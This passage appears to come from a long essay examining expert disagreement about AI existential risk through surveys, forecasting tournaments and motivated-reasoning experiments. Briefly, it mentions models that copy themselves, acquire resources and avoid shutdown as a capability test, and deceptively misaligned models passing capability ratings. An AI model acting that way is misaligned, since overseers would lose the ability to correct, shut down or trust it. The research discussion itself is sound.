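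Critics also objected to the guest list. One complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their agreement with a cluster of ideas, given them memos by prominent members of that cluster, polled them, and presented the result as what leaders in AI safety think. This critic guessed that the cluster represents about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser accepted that the event selected for concern about existential risk, but replied that attendees' votes had decided which memos were most prominent and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading the memos. Another critic listed five schools of thought that the event might have missed, including MIRI's, Anthropic's and that of campaigners for a pause. An attendee thought that about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

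Smaller studies have similar gaps. *Big Picture AI Safety* is based on interviews with 17 safety experts in 2023 and 2024. None was from MIRI, because none of the staff approached was available. Several of the 17 criticised MIRI, and the interviewer had little chance to hear its side. All 17 were at least somewhat persuaded that AI is an existential risk, so their disagreements don't show how the field compares with people who aren't persuaded.

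### Large surveys of AI researchers

To learn what researchers outside the safety field think, a team led by the research group AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports that 2,778 people took part in October 2023, 15% of those with working addresses. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The team also asked each respondent one of three more specific questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment, and the medians were 5%, 5% and 10%.

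On the extinction questions, researchers in industry and in universities had the same median, 5%. This is the largest available comparison of the two groups, and it does not support the idea that people who work at companies give lower estimates of catastrophe. Industry researchers were only slightly more hopeful about good outcomes. But "industry" covers everyone from engineers at small firms to staff of the frontier AI companies, so the total could easily hide a difference at the few companies that train the most capable models. Medians can also miss differences when so many people answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%.

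The team also asked how hard the problem is, which is unusual. Respondents read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Compared with other problems in AI, 36% called this one harder and 21% much harder. More than half also thought it very important or among the most important problems in the field, although they generally didn't consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Most respondents have no career in alignment to justify, so it isn't only safety researchers who think the problem is hard. However, a problem can be harder than most others in AI and still be solvable in time. There is also no published split of these answers by employer.

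The median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it. As with Field's familiarity results, people may have become worried by thinking about the question, or thought about it because they were already worried, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. The gap is much smaller than the one between AI researchers and the summit's attendees. The odds at a median of 25% are about six times the odds at a median of 5%, which is a smaller shift than self-selection alone produced in the earlier model.

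### The people who did not answer

When 85% of the people invited to a survey don't answer, the results can suffer from non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer differ in opinion from those who don't. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, published in early 2024, reported several complaints of this kind about the AI Impacts survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions because many seemed written from a "doomer" perspective. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the invitation, as she does most emails from strangers. She thought the people who did respond would be mostly junior or keen to have their voices heard, and she noted that the survey team had not invited authors from the main AI ethics conferences.

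A small difference between respondents and nonrespondents could change the headline result. In the question on long-run effects, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If only 48% of nonrespondents would have done the same, the share among everyone invited would be just under half, and the median would fall below 5%.

As a precaution, the team described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50 for taking part. Of those who started, 95% finished. The team also looked up public information about 369 people who had answered and 589 who hadn't. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average, which supports Mitchell's guess about seniority. But 59% of the highly cited researchers who did respond gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, almost the same as in the whole sample,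 so the shortage of senior people probably made little difference.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered the critics in 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. Her best evidence comes from respondents who had discussed the social effects of very advanced AI a few times at most. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%, so the result can't be due to worried enthusiasts. But sceptics may have refused to take part, as Dietterich did. About 15% of the people who opened the questionnaire left without answering anything. Grace thinks few of them left because of the extinction questions, since human extinction first appears on the third page.

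AI Impacts later asked people who declined its 2024 survey to explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Grace thought 10% was a generous estimate of the share of non-respondents who had stayed away because of their opinions. If 10% of non-respondents were sceptics who would all have answered below 5%, and the rest resembled the respondents, about 53% of everyone invited would still answer at least 5%. Refusals on that scale would therefore probably not bring the median below 5%, but a general tendency for less worried people to ignore the email could.

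Non-response matters more for comparisons between employers. The share of industry researchers among respondents was only 61% of their share among non-respondents. Reweighting the sample would barely move the overall median, since industry and academia had the same median. But if the industry researchers who didn't respond were more optimistic than those who did, there is a real difference between the two sectors that the survey results don't show.

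The survey's sponsors have views on the subject too. Scientific American noted that AI Impacts had received money from funders who also support campaigns about existential risk. Grace replied that funding for such work was easy to find, and that much of the money went on payments meant to reduce bias. Her account of her own motives can't settle whether the survey was biased. But the team registered its analysis plan in advance and published the questions and anonymised answers, so critics can check whether the reporting was slanted. It would be harder to detect a slant in the choice of questions.

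### How the question changes the answer

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) thought that asking researchers for the probability of extinction hid the range of their opinions and left no room for other concerns. In June and July 2024 they wrote to 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers and asked, among other things, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of respondents named existential risk. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%) were more common answers.

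The survey's reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 responses analysed are about 4% of those invited, well below the 15% in the AI Impacts survey. The researchers offered no payment, and they accept that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer.

The 3.4% is a share of people, while the 5% from the AI Impacts survey is a probability, so the first figure doesn't refute the second, though newspaper readers could easily think it does. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction and a 95% chance of widespread fake news may well name fake news as the main worry. A question that allows only one answer will therefore hide almost any danger that people consider serious but unlikely. When asked for the probability of extinction, respondents have to focus on that danger, even if they would never have raised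 it themselves.

The result also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk (3%). Combining them all gives up to 12%, depending on how many answers fell into several categories. Misuse and malicious use could also be combined, and together reach about 20%, so existential risk would remain a minority concern under either method. But reporting "up to 12%" would have given a rather different impression from reporting "3%". O'Donovan and colleagues present their finding as a corrective to the safety field's focus on speculative risks, so they too had a preferred answer, as critics say AI Impacts' team did.

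They found only modest differences between sectors. Researchers at firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and more of them named hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%) as their main worry. Respondents were divided more sharply by whether they consider AGI inevitable. About 5% of those who do named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who don't. This worry was more closely related to what people expected of the technology than to where they worked.

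Even among surveys that ask for a number, the format can greatly affect the answers. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), the median was 5% when people gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they filled in the X in "1 in X" after seeing examples of unlikely events such as death by lightning. The two medians are about 13.6 apart in log-odds, compared with a gap of 2.7 between the MIRI and OpenAI averages in 2021.

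It isn't obvious which answer is closer to what people believe. People asked for a percentage may pick a small whole number when they mean "almost never", but the lightning example may equally have pulled their answers down. AI Impacts argues that the percentage format is unlikely to explain its own result, because a researcher who meant one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%, and because many respondents gave 10% or more, which is hard to interpret as a clumsily written tiny number. That is a reasonable defence of the claim that AI researchers see a real risk, but it is less help in deciding whether a particular 5% should have been 1%.

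Smaller changes in wording also have large effects, even on AI researchers. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The forecast year for a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although the two events are nearly the same. In the extinction questions, the median was 10% when the wording specified "human inability to control" AI systems as the cause and 5% when it allowed any cause, even though the broader question covers every case in the narrower one. Respondents were randomly assigned to the versions, so differences in who answered are unlikely to explain these gaps.

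The answer options can matter too. The essay on the institute's panel objects to a question that asked experts to match the future to one of three scenarios, because even the slowest assumed considerable progress by 2030 and so might influence what people counted as slow. In a reply, one of the report's co-authors defended the scenarios as one part of a larger set of questions, and argued that the difficulty of measuring very small probabilities is separate from the general effect of wording. The institute did correct how it had reported the answers. Panellists had predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, and the institute had reported those shares as if they were probabilities. The two differ, because a panellist who is 99% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario gives the same answer as one who is only 51% sure.

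If the question format shifted everyone's answers equally, two occupations given the same questionnaire could be compared even if neither group's percentages were right. But safety researchers are used to stating catastrophe estimates and many engineers are not, so a list of small probabilities might shift one group's answers much more than the other's. None of these surveys tested that. Comparing a safety group from one survey with a company group from another is even riskier, because both the format and the people differ.

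### Whether the belief or the job came first

The surveys offer fairly good evidence that people in the safety field are more worried than other AI researchers. They can't show whether people became worried before or after they entered the field, because they record each person's opinion and job at the same time.

Repeated surveys can't show whether individuals changed their minds unless the same people answer again. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in AI Impacts' surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. But each survey went to people who had recently published, and the published comparisons are between whole samples, not between the same person's answers over time. The stable median could mean that few people changed their minds, or that newcomers balanced out those who did. Field questioned the same people twice, but only minutes apart.

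Answers from people who had changed employers would be more useful. The 2021 questionnaire went to some people who had recently left OpenAI, but the published averages don't separate their answers from everyone else's. If those who left still shared their former colleagues' views, working at OpenAI would be a less likely cause of those views.

Dates occasionally help show whether a belief came before a change of work. The five MIRI staff gave their very pessimistic answers in 2021, well before the institute's 2024 strategy update. This supports MIRI's account that the pessimism came first, but it doesn't show whether they were already pessimists when MIRI hired them.

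## What forecasting tournaments and structured disagreements show

Forecasting studies can help show whether people would change their minds after hearing the other side, and whether they are any good at predicting AI. A survey can't show either, because it only records what people believe on one day. The studies' organisers pay participants for accuracy or persuasion, have them exchange arguments for weeks, and later compare their forecasts with what happened.

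Tournament organisers can't wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts about 2100, so they need another way to reward forecasters. In reciprocal scoring, participants give their own forecasts and also predict the other participants' forecasts, and those who predict the others best earn a bonus. The weakness of this method is that someone can predict other forecasters' answers well without knowing much about AI.

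### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on political and economic questions. The rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them. They could win prizes for written reasoning that improved other people's forecasts.

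Hadshar, writing with the institute, reported the median forecasts in the table. The last two rows cover a smaller group who answered a questionnaire after the tournament.

| Event by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 3% | 0.38% |
| The same, among those who answered the later questionnaire | 2% | 0.225% |
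| Human extinction, if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070 | 6% | 1% |

The experts put the odds of extinction about eight times as high as the superforecasters did, slightly less than the tenfold shift that self-selection alone produced in the earlier model. Different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive explain only part of the gap. When both groups assumed that it would arrive by 2070, the ratio of their odds fell from about nine to about six, which narrowed the gap by roughly a sixth on the log-odds scale. This comparison is rough because the two questions were worded slightly differently and only about 20 experts answered.

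These are catastrophe estimates, and alignment was a fairly small part of the debate behind them. The teams argued mainly about whether advanced AI would arrive soon enough and whether it would have a plausible way to kill everyone, including people in remote places. On alignment, the less worried participants pointed out that the safety field was growing and that AI systems might help with the research. The more worried participants replied that safety research was falling behind AI development and that developers might get only a few attempts.

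Participants took the risk from AI seriously even when their estimates of it were low. When they divided an imaginary extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among the various risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that months of debate hardly narrowed the gap between the two sides. They suggest that people seek evidence for their existing views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other participants would be about the long run.

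That pattern fits confirmation bias, but it would also appear if these participants sincerely expected AI to be harmless for some years and then dangerous, as in the hard world described earlier. Someone whose colleagues are mostly worried could easily overestimate other people's worry without having a motive to, as the organiser of the 2021 questionnaire may have done. The superforecasters were also just as hard to persuade as the experts.

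The format may have been partly to blame. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the subject before they came. Most teammates used anonymous usernames. Another participant doubted that comment threads suited such complicated topics, and a third wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn.

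Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts also gave lower estimates of risk. In the top fifth by reciprocal score, the median estimate of AI extinction risk was 0.24% among experts and 0.088% among superforecasters. This is weak evidence that better judges worry less, because only five experts were in that top fifth. Superforecasters, a small community whose members have discussed forecasts together for years, also scored better because they were better at predicting one another. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts' forecasts.

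### Experts selected for worry, or superforecasters for caution

Both groups were already selected in some way before the tournament began. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out much more often (51% against 19%). One commenter on the announcement argued that a forecasting tournament is a natural hobby for a superforecaster but a strange use of time for a busy specialist. The specialists who joined and stayed may therefore have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including that AI could end humanity. The commenter proposed personality tests to check this.

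Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological threats. This suggests that some of the disagreement comes from a broader belief about how fragile the world is. If AI experts had exaggerated only the danger that justified their own work, there would be no reason for their views on other dangers to be unusual. Specialists also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for both nuclear war and AI. The specialists' median for extinction through nuclear war was 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%, and the ratio for AI was about eight. As with the surveys, either self-selection or knowledge could explain this gap.

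Superforecasters may have been selected for caution. In one large project that compared them with other forecasters, questions stayed open for an average of 214 days. Few things change dramatically in that time, so forecasters who usually bet on the status quo will do well in such contests. Nobody knows whether that habit helps with forecasts about the rest of the century. Also, a talented forecaster who came to expect disaster from AI might have left to work on AI safety, and would then count as an expert.

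Some forecasters with good records are more worried than the typical superforecaster. A commenter gave the forecasting group Samotsvety and the prediction platform Metaculus as examples, but admitted that the sample was small and that confirmation bias might have influenced the choice.

The tournament can't show how much each kind of selection contributed. But if the superforecasters gave low estimates mainly because they hadn't studied the subject, their estimates should rise once they study it. The institute tested this in its next project.

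### Eight weeks of structured disagreement

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would change their minds. The institute ran it in April and May 2023. The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The other 11 participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well, and the organisers expected them to put the probability of a catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, the difference between the groups' estimates is little evidence of how common either view is.

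The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned group spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each was asked to summarise the other's view.

At the start, the median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100 was 0.10% among the sceptics and 25% in the concerned group. Eight weeks later the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The gap had shrunk by about 8% on the log-odds scale, but not all of that was due to the arguments. Six members of the concerned group had lowered their estimates and none had raised them. Three of the six cited the political response to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention.

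Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. Each group could list the other's main arguments in close to the other's own terms. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* pointed out one notable exception. The sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's argument that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics thought instead about the many things that must go wrong for humanity to perish. Carlsmith and Soares framed their very different estimates in these same two ways.

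In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director said he had seen no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have brought agreement. Nobody has tried discussing it for that long, so more time might still have helped.

### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes (questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe). They turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all resolving by 2030. None of these questions explained most of the gap between people's estimates.

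The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The report illustrates the question's effect with two participants under the aliases Yael and Blake. Yael, from the concerned group, started at 22.9%. She would go up to 30.5% if the testers found these abilities and down to 19.4% if they didn't. Blake, a sceptic, started at 0.20% and would barely move in either case. Both thought the testers probably wouldn't find the abilities, so they could expect the gap between them to shrink, but only by about one percentage point, or 5%.

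A person's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. A sceptic at 0.1% therefore can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of being at 1% or higher in 2030. The organisers asked about each event separately, so they don't know how people would react if several surprising events happened together.

For each group, the most important question about what would happen by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's median estimate would fall to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, but this would make no difference to most of the sceptics. The sceptics' estimate would rise to 1% if the median superforecaster's estimate of AI extinction rose to at least 5%.

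It can be reasonable to change your mind when people you trust change theirs, even if this looks like tribal loyalty, since they will probably have done so because of new evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues think this explanation is more likely than simple deference. But members of a group may still count one another's opinions as independent evidence, as described earlier. The two groups also largely distrusted each other's authorities, which is why the question about alignment researchers would probably push them further apart. The gap would narrow if the researchers halved their estimates, but both groups thought this unlikely. If the researchers did not, the concerned group's median would rise to about 32%, while most of the sceptics would stay where they were.

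### The part left to worldview

The two groups agreed more than their estimates of catastrophe suggest. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI (such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in well-being) at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. But the concerned group expected most of that danger before 2100, while the sceptics expected most of it later. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

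The institute attributes much of the remaining disagreement to different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. The institute didn't estimate how much of the gap these differences explain, and "worldview" is partly a label for the disagreement that the other explanations didn't account for.

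The institute says motivated reasoning may explain some of that remainder. A commenter on its summary thought AI safety researchers faced the stronger temptation, because being right would make them among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. That is a fair point about incentives, though superforecasters also have a reputation for sober judgement to protect. Another commenter suggested checking whether the concerned group also trusts long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. The project covered only AI, so it can't answer this.

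### How the forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the experts and the superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On three questions about AI scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the experts had given the actual results probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44%, and the superforecasters 9%, 7% and 20%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had thought 8.6% likely and the superforecasters 2.3%.

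If these four results were independent, their ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four probably had the same cause, the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models, so they are closer to a single result that favours the experts by two or four to one.

On questions about climate technology, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated carbon capture, the experts by more. Experts may generally expect their own field to advance quickly, which was correct for AI but not for hydrogen.

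Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a simple rule that assumed no change. Accuracy also had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, so the scores give no reason to trust either side's estimate of catastrophe.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, most of whom were worried about AI. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, from machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Half expected such machines by 2030.

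| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench; human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Everyday computer use (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity tasks (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
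| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

People who exaggerate how fast AI is advancing should overestimate its abilities. This group clearly overestimated them on only one of the five tests, and it underestimated revenue by almost half. It overestimated public concern the most, which resembles the tournament's finding that the most worried participants expected others to share their worry.

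These results include no unworried group, so they can't show whether worried people forecast better than unworried ones. Epoch AI compared people who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later, and found no significant difference in accuracy. The two sets of scores offer no evidence that worried groups predict AI progress worse, and in the tournament the more worried group was less surprised by that progress.

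The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, regularly asks more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters for predictions. In its first three rounds, superforecasters predicted less progress than experts on about a quarter of the questions where the two groups could be compared, and more on only 4%. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists differed from one another about as often as would be expected by chance. That counts against the idea that working in industry makes people expect faster progress. But only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for one of five leading AI companies, too few to rule out a difference among staff at those companies. These rounds covered AI's abilities and effects on society, and the organisers planned to cover safety and alignment later.

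### Why a good record on capabilities doesn't settle alignment

A person can correctly predict AI models' test scores for next year and still be wrong about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded Mechanize. They disagree by decades about when AI will match people, largely because they disagree about how much test scores reveal. It is even harder to infer from test scores how difficult alignment is. Hubinger and Leike can examine the same models and still disagree about the remaining problem.

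Even the questions about danger were mostly about ability. The forecasters in Epoch AI's analysis also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels for its models. They gave a 65% chance of an increase for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and both levels rose. Because these levels describe what a model could do or help someone do, a well-aligned model and a deceptively misaligned one could receive the same rating. METR's tests for self-copying and avoiding shutdown have the same limitation if they show only that a model can do these things when told to.

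Faster progress in AI capabilities leaves less time to solve alignment, so superforecasters who underestimated that progress have some reason to raise their estimates of catastrophe. By their own answers, though, artificial general intelligence arriving by 2070 would raise their estimate only to 1%, well below the experts' 6%.

One question in the adversarial collaboration came close to asking how hard participants thought alignment was. They estimated the chance that by 2030 there would be a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work. The median was 5% in both groups, even though their estimates of catastrophe were more than a hundredfold apart. If such a solution appeared, the concerned group's median for catastrophe would fall from 25% to 2%, while the sceptics' would stay at 0.1%. Participants made these forecasts in about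 ten minutes, and the groups may still disagree about whether people will solve alignment later. A panel chosen by the concerned group will decide in 2030 whether the solution exists, but its decision can't show which group judged the problem better, because their median forecasts were identical.

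## What experiments on motivated reasoning show

Nobody assigns people to AI companies or campaign groups at random, so surveys and tournaments can't show whether a job changed someone's beliefs. Psychologists and economists have run experiments that do assign roles at random. Some resemble the situation of a person whose work favours one answer, though none is about AI.

### Taking a side in a lawsuit

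In one series of experiments, two students negotiate a settlement in a lawsuit where a motorcyclist sues a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. They read the same 27 pages from a real Texas case, one as the motorcyclist and the other as the driver, and then try to agree on a payment. If they can't agree within 30 minutes, they must accept the award a judge chose after reading the same pages. Both pay legal fees for every five minutes of delay. Before bargaining, each student guesses the judge's award, with a small reward for a close guess, and writes down what a fair settlement would be.

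The students have a reason to guess accurately, and they know that the other side has identical information. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) reported in *Creating Convergence* that the motorcyclists' guesses in earlier rounds of this research were still almost twice as high as the drivers'. In their own experiment with business students, 26 pairs received no special instructions. The two sides' guesses of the judge's award differed by about $21,800 on average in these pairs, and 35% of the pairs failed to settle. The judge had awarded $30,560.

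*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, a set of lecture notes by Autor (2006), describes a 1995 version of the experiment that varied when the students learned their role. Some learned it before reading the case, and others only after they had read it and made their guesses. The researchers expected that people would find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they had already made. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021), which compares several such experiments, reports that learning the role first widened the gap between the two sides' guesses by about $25,500 and the gap between their ideas of a fair settlement by about $26,000.

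The 1995 figures are probably too high, because the effect was smaller when another team repeated the experiment. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, again found that pairs settled less often when they knew their roles first, but the difference was much smaller. Schwardmann and colleagues calculated that the gaps in judgment were also only about half as large as in the original. Hippel and Hoeppner called their replication successful, although their own Bayesian analysis of settlement favoured no effect.

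Similar biases appear in pay negotiations. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found that negotiators' ideas of a fair outcome favoured their own side, and that more biased pairs had longer simulated strikes. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute such biases to people evaluating information selectively. They also describe a field study of real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, in which researchers asked each side which other school districts were comparable to theirs. Autor notes that the negotiators may have answered strategically, and that the field study was not an experiment. Alignment researchers also choose comparisons, and someone who compares alignment to building the steam engine has largely decided how hard it is before looking at any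 results.

### Debaters who persuade themselves

At international debating tournaments, the organisers randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a motion. Schwardmann and colleagues studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four tournaments between 2019 and 2021. Debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes without research, and answered a questionnaire just before the debate. In one debate, the motion was to regret the introduction of free movement in the European Union. Debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 poll thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. They also estimated the chance that the side supporting the motion would win most of the debates in other rooms. Accurate answers improved their chance of winning a cash prize.

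Before anyone knew the motions, the two groups' average answers to the factual questions were the same. After 15 minutes of preparation, each group thought the facts more favourable to its own side, with a gap of about 7 percentage points between them. Their predictions of who would win in the other rooms differed by about 6 points. Debaters also divided money between charities related to the motion and neutral ones, but the difference between the groups before the debate was small enough to be due to chance.

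Listening to the other side for an hour didn't close the gaps between the two sides' beliefs. Afterwards, the gaps were about 5 points on factual questions and 8 points on questions about the other rooms, and neither had changed by a statistically significant amount. The debaters could list more arguments for the opposing side than before, so they had been listening. On the second day of the online tournaments, about 80% of the gap on factual questions remained. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect either.

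These changes are modest. Near 50%, a 7-point gap changes the odds by a factor of about 1.3. The average answers of MIRI and OpenAI staff in the 2021 questionnaire differed by a factor of about 15 in the odds. A job lasts much longer than a debate and brings a salary and colleagues, so its effect could be far larger, but nobody has measured it. The debaters' self-persuasion was about a fifth as large as the average in seven laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that laboratory researchers picked unusually divisive topics, or that journals preferred to publish large effects.

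Two older experiments suggest that paying people to endorse something can change their minds, though a larger payment doesn't necessarily change them more. Chen and Gesche (2017) found that participants offered a commission for recommending a particular investment became 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves. In Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), people told others that a boring task was enjoyable. Those paid $1 for this later rated the task 1.8 points higher than unpaid participants did, on a scale from −5 to 5, but those paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. The usual explanation is that $20 was reason enough to say the task was enjoyable, so people had less need to believe it.

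Part of the change in the debaters' beliefs may not have come from what they wanted to believe. They prepared by looking for arguments for their own side, found more of them, and didn't fully allow for their one-sided search. Schwardmann and colleagues found that this explained some of the gap. A researcher who has spent five years building the case that alignment is hard, or that it is tractable, has the same problem even if she would be glad to be wrong. Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side also scored better, so a spokesperson for a company or campaign may benefit from sincerely believing the message.

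### Choosing, judging and testing evidence

Other experiments look at separate stages of thinking. Herd reviews many of them in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*.

In a typical study of how people choose evidence, participants see a list of article titles and pick some to read. A 2009 meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.92 in favour of material that agreed with the reader. According to Herd, this means people choose almost two agreeable pieces for every disagreeable one.

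Herd estimates that people also typically rate the quality of evidence 8–16% higher when it supports their views. Taber and Lodge (2006) found differences of 30–40% among participants who had strong political views and knew the subject well, even though everyone had been told to be objective. These participants spent 25–50% longer on arguments they disagreed with and used the time mainly to attack them. On average they had more than six critical thoughts about each such argument and about half a thought in its favour. Celniker and Ditto (2024) found that participants rated a study's methods much lower when its results conflicted with their politics than when they didn't know the results.

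Dawson and colleagues (2002) used a well-known card puzzle to study how people test claims. In the standard version, people check a rule such as "every card with a vowel on the front has an odd number on the back". A card showing an even number could disprove the rule, because there might be a vowel on its other side, but only about a quarter of people turn it over. Dawson's team gave participants rules with a personal meaning, such as one implying that they might die early. About 50% of participants properly tried to disprove the rule when it was unwelcome, compared with about 15% otherwise.

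Wanting a claim to be false can improve a person's reasoning about it. A campaigner may find a real flaw in a company's reassuring safety test, and an engineer may find a real flaw in an argument for catastrophe, because each was hoping to find one. Both objections can be sound even if neither person looks as hard at evidence and arguments they like.

The evidence on memory is weaker. In some of the studies Herd looked at, people remembered arguments they agreed with up to about 10% better. In others there was no difference, or people remembered the arguments they disagreed with better.

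Expectations can affect what evidence people produce. Autor describes an experiment by Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky (2003), in which volunteers played detectives questioning suspects about a mock theft. The experimenters told some detectives that 80% of suspects were guilty and others that 20% were. Other volunteers, who only heard recordings of the interviews, judged 40% of suspects guilty when the detectives had been told 80%, and 30% when they had been told 20%, a difference just short of statistical significance. This is closer to confirmation bias than to motivated reasoning, because the experiment varied what the detectives expected rather than what they wanted. People who test AI models for deception also begin with expectations, which may influence how hard they press and when they stop.

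### Whether expertise protects

More experienced debaters were less biased on factual questions. The gap between the two sides was about 4 points among debaters with more than the median experience and 10 points among the rest. But experienced debaters were just as biased as everyone else about who would win in other rooms.

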